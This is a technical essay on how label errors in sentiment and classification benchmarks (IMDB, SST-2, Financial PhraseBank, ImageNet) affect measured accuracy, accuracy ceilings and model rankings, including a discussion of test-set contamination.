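The results don't support treating agreement between annotators as a strict limit on the classifier's performance. Measured by alpha, the classifier scored higher than the agreement between annotators in four of the eight language datasets, although by only 0.001 in Albanian, and also on the stock tweets. Measured by accuracy, the share of labels that match, it did so in six of the eight and on the stock tweets. Mozetič and colleagues prefer alpha because accuracy ignores the order of the classes.

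They also warn that agreement between annotators is a poor guide when its alpha is below 0.4. That rule leaves English, Polish, Slovenian and the stock tweets. Of these, only the stock tweets break the bound, with an alpha of 0.475 for the classifier and 0.438 for the annotators. A later round of double labeling raised the annotators' alpha to 0.482, just above the classifier's.

Some of the excess arises because the two figures describe different tweets. In the joint Serbian, Croatian and Bosnian dataset, agreement was measured only on 1,880 Serbian tweets. A single, fairly consistent annotator labeled all the Croatian tweets, and another labeled the Bosnian ones. The classifier's alpha on Croatian was 0.590, much higher than the low Serbian agreement would suggest was possible.

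But a classifier can beat the agreement between annotators even when both figures come from the same tweets. Suppose there are two classes and each annotator is right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong:

> agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

If two annotators choose between two labels, err independently and are each right 90% of the time, they agree 82% of the time. A model's accuracy ceiling is 90% when scored against one annotator's labels, because only that annotator's mistakes count, and higher against a majority vote of several annotators.

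| Agreement between two annotators | Flawless model against one annotator | Against a majority of three | Against a majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 81.6% | 91.1% | 95.4% |
| 82% | 90.0% | 97.2% | 99.1% |
| 90% | 94.7% | 99.2% | 99.9% |

A similar calculation for three classes puts the accuracy of the English annotators at about 80% to 82%, depending on how often their wrong answers coincide. A perfect classifier would then have matched roughly 80% of the given labels. The actual classifier matched 63.9%, about 16 points less, although this is close to the annotators' agreement rate of 67.5%.

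The Polish classifier stopped improving after about 150,000 tweets, close to the level of the annotators' agreement, and Mozetič and colleagues conclude that labeling more tweets would not have been worthwhile. Under the same assumptions, though, the ceiling for Polish was at least 74%, and the classifier had reached only 62.6%. All six classifiers they compared were older types that rely mostly on which words and word pairs a tweet contains. The plateau may well have been a limit of those classifiers, and a better one could have continued to improve on the same labels.

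Agreement can also be higher than the ceiling, because annotators share some mistakes. If all of them misread the same 5% of tweets and make no other errors, they always agree, but a flawless model scores 95% against their labels. Annotators could easily misread ironic tweets in the same way when they see them without context. High agreement therefore doesn't prove that the labels are right. A classifier that scores above the agreement rate hasn't necessarily learned label errors, either.

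*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) uses agreement more carefully, to derive an upper limit on the average annotator's accuracy and then estimate how likely a model is to be more accurate than that annotator. The simplest limit of this kind assumes that two annotators are equally accurate and make mistakes independently. Because they agree whenever both are right, their accuracy can't exceed the square root of their agreement rate. If they agree 82% of the time, the limit is 90.6%. The paper concludes that some sentiment classifiers were already more accurate than the average annotator.

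*Ex Machina* (2016) directly compared a model with groups of annotators who had checked Wikipedia comments for personal attacks. It split each comment's annotators at random into two groups and used the pooled judgment of one group as the correct answer. The model predicted that answer better than the pooled judgment of three annotators from the other group. The model had probably averaged out individual annotators' mistakes in its training labels.

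### Financial sentences sorted by agreement

If agreement reflects label quality, a model should score higher on items annotators agree about. Financial PhraseBank makes this easy to check because it comes in subsets by level of agreement. Malo, Takala and colleagues (2013), in *Good Debt or Bad Debt*, collected almost 5,000 sentences from English news about companies listed in Helsinki. Sixteen people with a background in business or finance labeled them as positive, negative or neutral from an investor's point of view. Each sentence had five to eight annotators, and the majority decided the label.

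Araci (2019), in *FinBERT*, adapted the language model BERT to financial text and tested it on this dataset. Its accuracy was 86% on all the sentences and 97% on those with full agreement. *Can News Predict the Market?* (2026) reports 89.0% for a FinBERT model on the whole dataset and 94.7% on the sentences with at least 75% agreement, which implies about 75% on the 1,393 sentences with less agreement. RoBERTa, which is weaker on this task, falls from 63.9% to about 54% between the same two groups.

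Wrong labels must explain some of this drop, since a narrow majority is more likely to be wrong than a unanimous vote. But for FinBERT's true accuracy to be the same on both groups, more than a fifth of the majority labels in the low-agreement group would have to be wrong. A simpler explanation for part of the drop is that sentences people disagree on are also harder for a model to classify.

The distribution of votes supports this. Malo and colleagues had all 16 annotators label the same 150 sentences, and pairs of annotators agreed on 74.9% of them on average. If every sentence were equally hard and annotators made mistakes independently, that agreement rate would mean each annotator was right about 86% of the time. The last column of the table shows the vote patterns this would produce, as ranges because the number of annotators per sentence varies.

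| Annotators who chose the majority label | Sentences | Actual share | Expected share if all sentences were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,262 | 47% | 30–47% |
| 75–99% | 1,191 | 25% | 38–61% |
| Less than 75% | 1,392 | 29% | 7–25% |

The votes are unanimous or sharply divided more often than they would be if annotators disagreed only through random slips, which would leave many sentences with just one or two dissenters. We would expect this pattern if some sentences were easy and others hard. A few careless annotators could not produce it alone, because each annotator received a random selection of sentences. *Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025) accordingly uses agreement levels to measure how ambiguous a sentence is.

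Most of the difficult sentences are those that could be either positive or neutral. In Malo and colleagues' agreement test, annotators agreed on that choice only 75.2% of the time, compared with 94.2% for negative versus neutral, and they almost never confused positive with negative. Malo and colleagues attribute the difficulty to "company glitter", their term for the upbeat phrasing that firms use about themselves whether or not the news matters. Their example is a sentence about a long-standing partnership that will give a shipping company the opportunity to update its fleet.

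Their own classifier had trouble with the same distinction. Its F1 score for positive sentences fell from 0.74 on the unanimous subset to 0.59 on the full dataset, while its score for negative sentences fell only from 0.81 to 0.74. One of the annotators then reviewed 300 of the classifier's mistakes and could give several causes for each. The most common, at 43%, was that the sentence needed more context. The annotator cited borderline sentences in 2.7% of cases and wrong training labels in 1.3%. An annotator may be slow to fault the team's own labels, and a better classifier would make fewer real mistakes, which would raise the share due to labels. Still, most of this classifier's errors seem to have come from the difficulty of the sentences.

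An invented example with two classes shows how the two causes can combine. A model is right on 97% of easy sentences and 80% of hard ones, and five annotators vote on the label of each sentence. If each annotator is right 75% of the time on the hard sentences, the majority is right on about 90% of them. If the model's mistakes are unrelated to the label errors, its measured accuracy is about 74% on the hard sentences, compared with 97% on the easy ones, where nearly all the labels are right. Of this 23-point drop, 17 points come from harder sentences and 6 from wrong labels.

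Keeping only the sentences on which all annotators agree removes many wrong labels, but it also removes many sentences that FinBERT would get wrong even if every label were right. Its 97% accuracy on the unanimous sentences is therefore not an estimate of its true accuracy on the whole dataset.

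## Experiments that add or remove label errors

In Financial PhraseBank, the sentences with the least reliable labels are also the hardest, so it is difficult to tell how much of a lower score comes from the labels. An experimenter can avoid this problem by corrupting some of the labels in a set of texts and scoring the same model on the same texts against both the corrupted and the original labels. The first score is the measured accuracy, and the second is the true accuracy if the original labels were right.

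### Reviews with 5% of the labels corrupted

Chong and colleagues ran this experiment on IMDB and on the Amazon collection from the crowd-worker audits, whose three classes are one, three and five stars. They corrupted 5% of the labels, including those in the validation set, a separate set of texts for choosing between candidate models. They trained 40 versions of a language model on corrupted data, each with different settings, picked the version that scored best on the validation set, and scored it on the test set.

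They then chose and tested a model again using partly corrected labels. They ranked the items by loss and corrected the labels of the most suspect 5%. The 40 models stayed the same, so the corrections could affect only which model was chosen and how well it appeared to perform.

| | IMDB | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| **Chosen and tested on corrupted labels** | | |
| Measured accuracy | 90.1% | 88.3% |
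| True accuracy | 94.2% | 91.0% |
| True rank among the 40 models | 10th | 1st |
| **Chosen and tested on corrected labels** | | |
| Measured accuracy | 95.1% | 90.7% |
| True accuracy | 95.1% | 90.8% |
| True rank among the 40 models | 4th | 5th |
| **True accuracy of the best model** | 95.8% | 91.0% |

The added errors made measured accuracy 4.1 points lower than true accuracy on IMDB and 2.7 points lower on Amazon. After correction, the two were almost the same. This doesn't prove that correction removed nearly all the errors, because a model similar to the one that ranked the suspected errors will often predict the wrong labels that the ranking missed.

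"True accuracy" here means agreement with the original star-based labels, which Chong and colleagues assumed to be free of errors. Their crowd workers found label errors in at least 3.6% of the IMDB test reviews, including reviews on which the workers reached no majority. The experiment isolates the effect of the added errors, but 95.8% isn't a reliable estimate of how often the best model is right.

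If the errors are unrelated to the model's mistakes, the two-class formula predicts a measured accuracy of 89.8% for IMDB, close to the actual 90.1%. For Amazon, the three-class version predicts about 86.7%, 1.6 points below the actual figure. Random variation in which labels were corrupted would usually shift the result by little more than 0.1 points on 25,000 reviews, so something else must explain the difference.

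The most likely reason is that the errors fell unevenly on the three classes. Chong and colleagues took their procedure from the original work on confident learning, which treats label errors as depending on an item's class. Three-star reviews are probably the hardest for a model. If most of the corrupted labels were on those reviews, the model would be right less often on the mislabeled reviews than on the rest. It would produce exactly the measured result if it was right on 77% of the mislabeled reviews and gave the same wrong label as the dataset on the other 23%. Training on the corrupted labels could add to the effect. If many three-star reviews were labeled "positive" in training, the model would more often label borderline ones "positive" and match the same kind of error in the test set. Uneven errors matter less on IMDB, because it has only two classes and a model that is right 94%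 of the time can't be much worse on one of them.

The gap would also disappear if only about 3.1% of the Amazon test labels had actually changed. Per-class accuracy would help decide between these explanations.

### Choosing a model with wrong validation labels

On IMDB, the model selected with the corrupted validation labels was 1.6 points less accurate than the best of the 40 candidates. With corrected labels, the gap was 0.7 points. *Working with Label Errors in NLP* (2022), a blog post by the same researchers, gives the number of candidates as 25, and tenth place would be a worse result among 25 than among 40.

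Label errors unrelated to the models' own mistakes shouldn't change which model is best on average. At a 5% error rate, they shrink a true lead of 1.6 percentage points to about 1.4. If two models disagree on 6% of reviews, a validation set of more than about 1,100 reviews would normally be large enough to detect such a lead. With 40 candidates, though, a mediocre model can more easily score highest by chance.

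The errors may also have favored some candidates. If the corruption relabeled more negative reviews as "positive" than positive reviews as "negative", a candidate that leaned towards predicting "positive" would gain. This could happen even if the corruption did not depend on the text of the reviews.

On Amazon, selecting a model with the corrupted validation labels picked the best one, while the corrected labels picked the fifth best, which scored 0.2 points lower. The experiment used one corrupted version of each dataset, so it shows that wrong validation labels can lead to a worse choice, but not how often they do.

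### Random errors and errors people make

Chong and colleagues had to create artificial label errors for IMDB because each review has only one label. For TweetNLP, they could use mistakes that people had actually made, because several people had labeled each word. The dataset contains 1,827 tweets in which experts marked each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, and crowd workers later labeled the same words.

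They corrupted the expert labels in five ways, at eight levels from 0% to 20%. Two methods were artificial. One replaced labels completely at random, and the other made some classes more likely to be confused than others. The other three used human disagreement:

- replacing random labels with ones that some annotator had given instead
- picking an annotator at random and adopting all of that person's deviations from the final labels, then repeating this with other annotators
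- adopting the crowd's majority label where it differed from the experts' label

With artificial errors, the model's true accuracy stayed high even at the highest error levels, while its measured accuracy fell. With the harder kinds of human error, true accuracy fell steadily as the error rate rose, but measured accuracy appeared to rise.

The difference arises because human errors, unlike random ones, follow patterns in the text that a model can learn. In an example from the blog post, crowd workers label the noun "advice" as a verb, presumably because they confuse it with "advise". A model trained on these labels can repeat the mistake wherever the word occurs.

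The crowd's majority label was wrong for 20.5% of the words, so a model that labeled every word correctly would have a measured accuracy of about 79.5%. In the model-selection experiment on these labels, the chosen model had a measured accuracy of 89.3% and a true accuracy of 82.0%. Together, these rates imply that it reproduced between 48% and 68% of the crowd's errors. Correction guided by a model barely helped, as measured accuracy fell only to 88.5% and true accuracy stayed at 82.0%, probably because the model that ranked the suspect labels had learned the same errors.

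There is some evidence that the real errors in IMDB resemble the human errors in the part-of-speech tweets, although the tasks differ. Chong and colleagues compared the losses of mislabeled and correctly labeled items, where a high loss means that the model assigns the given label a low probability. The distance between the two distributions was 5.04 for random errors added to IMDB and 2.67 for real errors that crowd workers had confirmed. For the tweets, it was 5.62 for random errors and between 2.33 and 4.02 for human ones. In IMDB, the losses of real errors are therefore closer to those of correct labels than the losses of random errors are. The comparison probably understates this difference between real and random errors, because the confirmed errors came from a list of the reviews with the highest losses.

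The 5% experiment on IMDB may therefore show a larger drop in measured accuracy than the same number of real errors would cause. The model would reproduce some of the real errors, and those predictions would count as correct.

In *NOISEBENCH*, Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) found a similar contrast in a task where a model marks names in news articles. They trained a model on several versions of the same sentences and tested it on clean labels. With clean training labels, its F1 score was 94.0 out of 100. With the original annotators' labels, which had a 5.5% error rate, it was 89.8. With a 5.9% rate of simulated errors, which copied how often annotators confused each pair of classes, it was 93.7. Real errors lowered the score more than simulated ones in five of the six comparisons, and by an average of 2.5 points more across all six. The exception was a set of labels produced by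 automatic rules.

Merdjanovska and colleagues also followed the model through 100 passes over the training data. It learned the correct patterns before memorizing simulated label errors, but it fitted real errors from the start. Stopping training early helps against random errors but should therefore do little against real ones. In their tests, even an ideal stopping point improved the score only slightly.

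Recent studies have reproduced part of this difference without human errors, by replacing labels with ones that are easy to confuse with the right answer. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), corrupting 20% of the training labels at random lowered a text classifier's accuracy by 3.4 points. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points when each wrong label was instead a class the model already tended to confuse with the right one. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) tested language models that learn from labeled examples in the prompt. With 30% of the labels wrong, random errors lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and easily confused labels lowered it by 7.0.

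A language model's labeling errors can also carry over to classifiers trained on its labels. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) compared a trained model's mistakes with those of the language model that had labeled its training data. About 79% of the names the trained model missed were in places where the language model had also made an error.

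### Sentiment models trained on wrong labels

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) is a controlled study whose data include the two-class Yelp sentiment set. It flipped 20%, 30% or 40% of the training labels at random and trained three language models on each version. It left the test labels unchanged, so the results show how errors in the training labels affect true accuracy, except where the original Yelp labels were wrong.

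| Training labels flipped | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | Llama-2 (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| 20% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
| 30% | 88.8% | 81.6% | 95.1% |
| 40% | 75.5% | 57.7% | 85.1% |

Qwen2 was the most accurate model with the original labels and by far the least accurate with 40% of them flipped. Llama-2 was 3.5 points more accurate with 30% of the labels flipped than with 20%, so results must vary by several points between training runs, and small differences in the table mean little. This variation is far too small to explain Qwen2's loss of 37 points.

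This is a real change in which model is best, and a test set with accurate labels will show it. A test set with the same share of flipped labels would show the same ranking but much smaller gaps. If 40% of the test labels were flipped, the 27-point gap between Llama-2 and Qwen2 would shrink to about 5.5 points.

These error rates are far higher than any audit has found in star-based reviews. With fewer errors, the effect on sentiment accuracy can be hard to see. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on a language model's labels instead of the original ones lost negligible accuracy on IMDB, although their predictions became less stable. On a product-sorting task with more classes, training on labels from a small language model cut accuracy from 96.3% to 66.1%.

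Removing errors from training data doesn't necessarily raise the measured score. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) tested removing suspect training labels, and reversing some of them, in data on apps that might disappear from Google's app store. Neither improved the results. One reason was that some of these changes affected fewer than 1% of the apps. Another was that the test labels came from the same process and contained the same errors, so a model that had stopped making those errors would lose points for correct predictions. Star-based review sets have the same problem when only the training labels are corrected.

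### Rankings of image classifiers

In the best-known experiment on model rankings, Northcutt and colleagues corrected the labels in ImageNet, a dataset of photographs. The ranking of 34 models hardly changed on the whole test set, but it nearly reversed on the 1,428 mislabeled images that had an agreed replacement label. The small network ResNet-18 matched the corrected label on 82.4% of these images, compared with 66.3% for the much larger NASNet.

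Northcutt and colleagues then simulated test sets with more errors by randomly removing correctly labeled images. Mislabeled images made up 2.9% of the original set, excluding images without an agreed label. They report that ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50, a larger version of the same design, once this share reaches about 9%.

The 9% threshold is hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. ResNet-18 leads by 8.7 points on the mislabeled images, so for the two networks to tie when 9% of images are mislabeled, ResNet-50 could lead by only about 0.9 points on the correctly labeled ones. But the usual ImageNet accuracies of ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are roughly 70% and 76%, and with a 6-point lead for ResNet-50, they would tie when around 40% of images are mislabeled. The order can change as errors become more common, but probably not at a rate as low as 9%.

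The CIFAR-10 replication ranks 13 models on only 18 mislabeled images, so each image accounts for 5.6 percentage points of a model's accuracy on this set. The small network VGG-11 got 12 of them right, and the larger VGG-19 got 7.

Part of the reversal on ImageNet may also come from using a ResNet-50 network to select the images and propose the new labels. Networks of any size that make predictions similar to ResNet-50's would then match few of the original labels and many of the new ones.

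The individual scores fit this explanation. ResNet-18 matched only 6.5% of the original wrong labels, the lowest share of any network. Even AlexNet, a much older and weaker network, matched 11.1%. Seven designs appear twice in the ranking, once from the software library PyTorch and once from Keras. In six of the seven pairs, the PyTorch copy did better on the corrected labels, and the two copies of ResNet-50 came 2nd and 28th. Size can't explain a difference between two copies of the same design, but differences in training or image preparation might.

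Small networks didn't always do well either. Two versions of SqueezeNet, a very small network, ranked 32nd and 33rd of 34 on the corrected labels, just ahead of AlexNet. The reversal also disappears if a model gets credit for having the right label among its five best guesses. Larger models may still learn more label errors than smaller ones, but images selected by one network aren't enough to determine how much of the reversal this explains.

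Chong and colleagues warn of the same bias for text. They advise against using a model to guide label corrections in a test set meant for comparing different families of models, because the corrections may favor the models most similar to the one that guided them.

A fairer comparison would have people relabel every image, not just those picked by a model. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) applied such a relabeling to ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that an earlier model had failed to classify. People had marked the objects in all 50,000 ImageNet test images from scratch. Among the ImageNet images in ImageNet-Hard, 32% had no correct label.

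Even with that many errors, correcting the labels barely changed the ranking of 103 models. About 96% of model pairs kept their order, and models in the top ten moved by at most two places. On images that contained an object from one of ImageNet's classes, the best model's accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. After correction, 26% of its apparent mistakes counted as correct, but 13% of its apparent successes counted as mistakes because it had named something that wasn't in the picture.

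ImageNet-Hard probably has so many label errors because selecting images that a model gets wrong also selects mislabeled ones. When Guo selected the ImageNet images that 66 classifiers all misclassified, 61% were mislabeled, compared with 11.1% of the whole set.

### Rankings on other tasks

Other recent studies suggest that label errors usually do not change the ranking of models if they affect all the models alike. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) corrupted up to about 15% of the labels in a test of whether language models can judge how efficiently a program runs, and very few pairs of models changed places. A wrong label counts against every model that gives the right answer, so much of its effect cancels out in the difference between two models' scores. If each model were scored against its own random set of wrong labels, that difference would vary two to three times as much.

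Rankings are less stable when the errors favor certain answers. *RePOPE* (2025) relabeled a test of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. The errors were uneven across the two answers, and some models near the top of the original ranking dropped to the bottom. Relabeling could have the same effect on a sentiment test set if most of its errors were negative reviews labeled positive, because the original labels would favor models that lean towards "positive".

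Close rankings are also less reliable. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), replacing expert judges with crowd workers changed language models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. The six models stayed in the same order, but resampling the items gave a 28% chance that at least one would change rank. A longer list with smaller gaps would change more often. *SALUS* (2026) estimates that 37% of the labels in the public development set of a database-query leaderboard are wrong, and it advises caution about small differences at the top.

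Correcting labels can strongly favor recent models. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) reports that experts changed 211 labels in a test of which meaning a word has in context. The changes turned 190 of GPT-5.5's answers from wrong to right and 5 from right to wrong. GPT-5.5 couldn't have memorized the new labels, because they didn't exist when it was trained. But a panel of models had flagged the items for review, so the gain probably overstates how much GPT-5.5 would benefit from correcting label errors in general.

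### Rankings on sentiment data

No one seems to have published a similar before-and-after ranking of many classifiers on a sentiment test set. Xiao and colleagues scored three language models on their 120 relabeled tweets, but 120 tweets are too few to rank the models. Against the original labels, GPT-4o and Llama 3 both scored 78.3% and Phi-4 scored 76.7%, a difference of two tweets.

The nearest substitute is the choice among 40 models on IMDB, although those were versions of one model and the errors were artificial. The 328 real, correctable errors that Chong and colleagues found in IMDB with loss ranking make up 1.3% of the test set. Correcting them could change the accuracy gap between two classifiers by at most 2.6 points, and by about 0.26 points if the classifiers' accuracy on those reviews differed by 10 points.

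Scoring a few dozen classifiers on the 328 reviews would take little work, but language models selected those reviews, so the results could favor similar models, as the ImageNet ranking probably did. A random sample of reviews would avoid this bias, but at an error rate of 1.3%, people would have to reread about 7,700 reviews to find 100 correctable errors.

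## Published scores compared with the estimated ceilings

Label errors that are too few to change how models rank can still determine how much room is left for improvement on a test. The best published scores on IMDB and SST-2 are now so close to the estimated accuracy ceilings that the remaining room depends on which estimate one uses.

### The record on IMDB

Maas and colleagues reported the first IMDB score, 88.89%, in 2011. The table lists later scores, all of which are measured accuracies. Those up to 2022 are mainly of historical interest.

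| Year | Method | Trained on IMDB labels | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Reweighted word counts | yes | 91.22% |
| 2014 | Paragraph Vector | yes | 92.58% (doubtful) |
| 2014 | Three methods combined | yes | 92.57% |
| 2019 | Document vectors and word counts | yes | 97.42%, corrected to 93.68% |
| 2022 | RoBERTa and document vectors | yes | 95.94% |
| 2025 | Prompted language model | no | 93.7% |
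| 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted | no | 96.39% |
| 2026 | Six prompted language models combined | only to combine them | 96.73% |

*Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents* (2014) introduced Paragraph Vector, which turns each document into a list of numbers, and reported an error rate of 7.42%, or 92.58% accuracy. *Ensemble of Generative and Discriminative Techniques for Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews* (2014) got only 88.73% accuracy with essentially the same method. It lists the 2012 score of 91.22% as the previous record and reports 92.57% for its own combination of three methods.

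The 97.42% accuracy that Thongtan and Phienthrakul reported in 2019 resulted from a bug. Zhang and Arefyev (2022), in *The Document Vectors Using Cosine Similarity Revisited*, found that the program was supposed to join two numerical descriptions of the same review, but two files listed the reviews in different orders, so it usually joined descriptions of different reviews with the same label. A review that was hard to classify was therefore often paired with an easy one, which made the right label obvious. With the correct pairs, accuracy fell to 93.68%.

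The bug also explains how a score could exceed 97.1%, the ceiling implied by the original audit. A positive review mislabeled "negative" would usually be paired with a truly negative one, which would push the classifier towards the wrong label, the one scored as correct.

The most informative recent scores come from Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*. They asked twelve language models to classify 10,000 of the test reviews with a single word, without training them for the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest at 96.39%, followed by GPT-5-chat at 96.26%. The sampling error is a little under 0.4 points. They also combined models, using 80% of the reviews to choose and weight them and the rest to test the combinations. The best combinations had six models and averaged 96.73%.

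A poorly suited model or prompt can give a lower score. The language model in *Poodle* (2025) matched 93.7% of the labels on 5,000 reviews. Newer models may score higher.

### Has anyone exhausted IMDB?

The table gives ceilings calculated from the error counts of Northcutt and colleagues and Chong and colleagues. The ceiling depends on how many given labels a flawless model happens to match on no-majority items. In the "none" column the model matches none of those labels, so all errors lower the ceiling, and in the "all" column it matches every one, so only correctable errors do.

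| Check of 1,310 suspect reviews | Correctable | No majority | Ceiling, matching none | Ceiling, matching half | Ceiling, matching all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original crowd check | 173 | 552 | 97.1% | 98.2% | 99.3% |
| Recheck of the same reviews | 183 | 358 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Reviews chosen by loss ranking | 328 | 581 | 96.4% | 97.5% | 98.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 0.7 points below the lowest ceiling from the original check and 2.9 points below the highest. Under the strictest count in the last row, it has reached the ceiling and the test can't measure further improvement, but under the most lenient count it could still gain 2.3 points, or about 575 reviews.

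A realistic ceiling probably lies between the "none" and "half" columns. A model has to answer "positive" or "negative" even when a review is mixed, so it will match some of these labels by chance. It will probably match fewer than half, because a classifier selected these reviews for having improbable labels.

Undetected errors would lower all of these ceilings, by about 0.95 points for each 1% of the unchecked reviews that is mislabeled. If 2% of the unchecked reviews had correctable errors, the 98.7% in the last row would become 96.8%.

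The scores also provide a rough check on the error estimates. Chong and colleagues assumed a total error rate of 5% when they evaluated their detection method, which would put the ceiling at 95%. Six of the twelve language models scored higher. Either 5% is too high, or it includes many no-majority items whose labels the models matched, or the models reproduce some of the errors.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's score implies about 900 misses on the full test set. If it was right on all 328 correctable errors and matched half of the 581 no-majority labels, about 620 of those misses would not be clear mistakes, and it would be wrong on only a little over 1% of the remaining reviews.

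The language models also tend to miss the same reviews. Turkmen and colleagues estimate the correlation between the models' errors at 0.90 on IMDB, compared with 0.55 on medical questions and 0.60 on exam questions from many subjects. They attribute the overlap to ambiguous reviews, such as sarcastic ones. Wrong labels would have the same effect, because every model that classifies a mislabeled review correctly is marked wrong.

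Their analysis includes a formula for the lowest error rate that any number of models can reach by pooling their answers, if all are equally accurate and equally correlated:

> lowest error rate = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

α is the accuracy of each model, ρ is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an accuracy of 96.39% and a correlation of 0.90, the result is 2.9%. Even an unlimited number of such models would match only 97.1% of the labels. The agreement with the original audit's ceiling is a coincidence, since the models share real mistakes as well as correct answers on mislabeled reviews. But it does suggest that combining more models of this kind won't raise the IMDB score much further.

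### SST-2 and the human baseline

Socher and colleagues introduced the Stanford Sentiment Treebank in 2013, along with a method that reached 85.4% on the two-class task. This task, SST-2, later became one of the nine in GLUE, a benchmark for comparing general-purpose language models. *Bag of Tricks for Effective Language Model Pretraining and Downstream Adaptation* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) lists the GLUE scores as of January 2022. On SST-2, T5 scored 97.5%, ERNIE 97.8% and the paper's own model, Vega v1, 97.9%. The human baseline was 97.8%, and the paper describes Vega v1 as the first model to exceed it.

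In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) obtained that baseline by paying crowd workers to label 500 random test sentences. The workers first read instructions and practiced on 20 sentences, whose labels they could reveal. Anyone who got less than 65% right was excluded. Five workers then labeled each test sentence, and their majority vote matched the given label on 489 of the 500 sentences (97.8%).

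This is also a small relabeling study of SST-2. Treating the majority vote as correct gives an error rate of 2.2% and a ceiling of 97.8%, with a sampling interval of roughly 96% to 99%. Five votes on two possible answers always produce a majority, so all 11 mismatches count as correctable errors. Some would probably have had no majority if workers could have answered "neutral".

The disputed labels seem to be close calls rather than obvious mistakes. Whenever all five workers agreed, their answer matched the given label, so at least one worker must have chosen the given label on each of the 11 disputed sentences. BERT matched the given label on only 97.5% of the unanimous sentences, which means that in 2019 it was still making real mistakes on easy ones.

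The 4.1% error rate estimated for five-class SST doesn't apply to SST-2. If it did, the ceiling would be 95.9%, two points below Vega v1's score.

Vega v1's 0.1-point lead over the human baseline is too small to be meaningful. It equals about two sentences on the full test set of 1,821, while the sampling error of the human figure is about 1.3 points. The people and the model also labeled different numbers of sentences. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) criticizes the same problem in a later benchmark.

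Even a clear lead would not prove that a model reads sentences better than people do. The workers were not experts and had seen 20 practice sentences, whereas a model can train on about 67,000 labeled examples. It can learn how the original annotators tended to label borderline sentences, including any habits that a careful reader would reject. Declerck and colleagues similarly say of wrong and ambiguous labels in general that a system can find accidental patterns that lead it to the expected answer, while a person has only the text.

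### Yelp and Amazon

In 2015, Zhang and colleagues reported best accuracies of 95.6% on two-class Yelp and 95.1% on two-class Amazon. In the 2026 experiment with flipped Yelp labels, the best of three language models scored 94.4% when trained on the original labels. That is lower than the best Yelp score from 2015, so it is weak evidence of what current models can do.

Neither set has a comparable ceiling, because the audits used a different Amazon collection and nobody seems to have audited the two-class Yelp test set.

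### Test labels in training text

An underestimated ceiling or learned label errors can explain a score above the ceiling, but so can test labels in the model's training text.

This last possibility is especially relevant to IMDB, because its labels come from a public website that normally shows each reviewer's score beside the review. A language model could therefore have been trained on a review and its score even if the dataset itself was not in its training data. *Harnessing large-language models to generate private synthetic text* (2023) reports that the training data for GPT-2, an early language model, included 183,080 pages from IMDB and 36,188 from Yelp. It also reports that 136 reviews from the IMDB dataset, or 0.3% of it, appeared in C4, a large collection of web text, though the search covered only part of C4.

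The evidence for SST-2, which is part of GLUE, is less specific. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) searched C4 for exact copies of GLUE test items and found from under 2% to over 50% of the items, depending on the task. It found no copies with labels. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) also found GLUE items in web collections, although most of the 82 datasets it searched for were absent.

When the training text is secret, researchers can only test the model itself. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, gave models the name of a dataset and the beginning of one of its texts, then asked for the rest. They considered a test set exposed if the model completed at least one of ten texts exactly or two almost exactly. By this criterion, GPT-4 had been exposed to the test sets of a news dataset, a reasoning dataset and a summarization dataset. The study also included IMDB and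 Yelp reviews but does not name them as exposed. A model could still have memorized a review's score without being able to reproduce the review.

Seeing labeled test sentences in training doesn't necessarily raise a model's score. Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, mixed labeled SST sentences into the Wikipedia text on which they trained BERT. After further training on the task, they compared its accuracy on test sentences it had seen and sentences it had not. With 200 copies of each sentence, BERT scored almost 40 points higher on the seen sentences in five-class SST. With 100 copies and ten times as much Wikipedia text, the difference was less than 1 point, even though BERT could still recall some of the labels. A larger version of BERT gained 2 to 4 points with the larger amounts of Wikipedia text, so the smaller model's result may not hold for today's much larger models.

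Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, trained GPT-2 from scratch with and without SST-2 in its training text. Its accuracy was 48.3% without the sentences, 54.9% with the sentences alone, and 51.0% with the sentences and labels. They suggest that labels matter less for classification because the task depends mainly on understanding the text. But 56% of the sentences were positive, so always answering "positive" would have scored higher than all three versions. The experiment therefore can't show how exposure affects a model that is good at the task.

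### Scoring models on the mislabeled reviews

A more direct test is to score a model only on reviews with known label errors, against both the given and the corrected labels. The 328 correctable errors from the loss-ranking check are enough to estimate, to within about five percentage points, how often a model matches the corrected labels.

Overall accuracy can't replace this test. A model that scored 99% on IMDB would have to reproduce at least 78 of the 328 label errors, but one that scores 96.4% could have reproduced any number of them, from none to all.

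If a model mostly gives the corrected labels, it has not learned or memorized these errors. If it mostly gives the original labels, new readers should judge the reviews without seeing either label. If they agree with the model, the corrections were wrong and the estimated ceiling was too low, but if they agree with the corrections, the model is reproducing real labeling errors.

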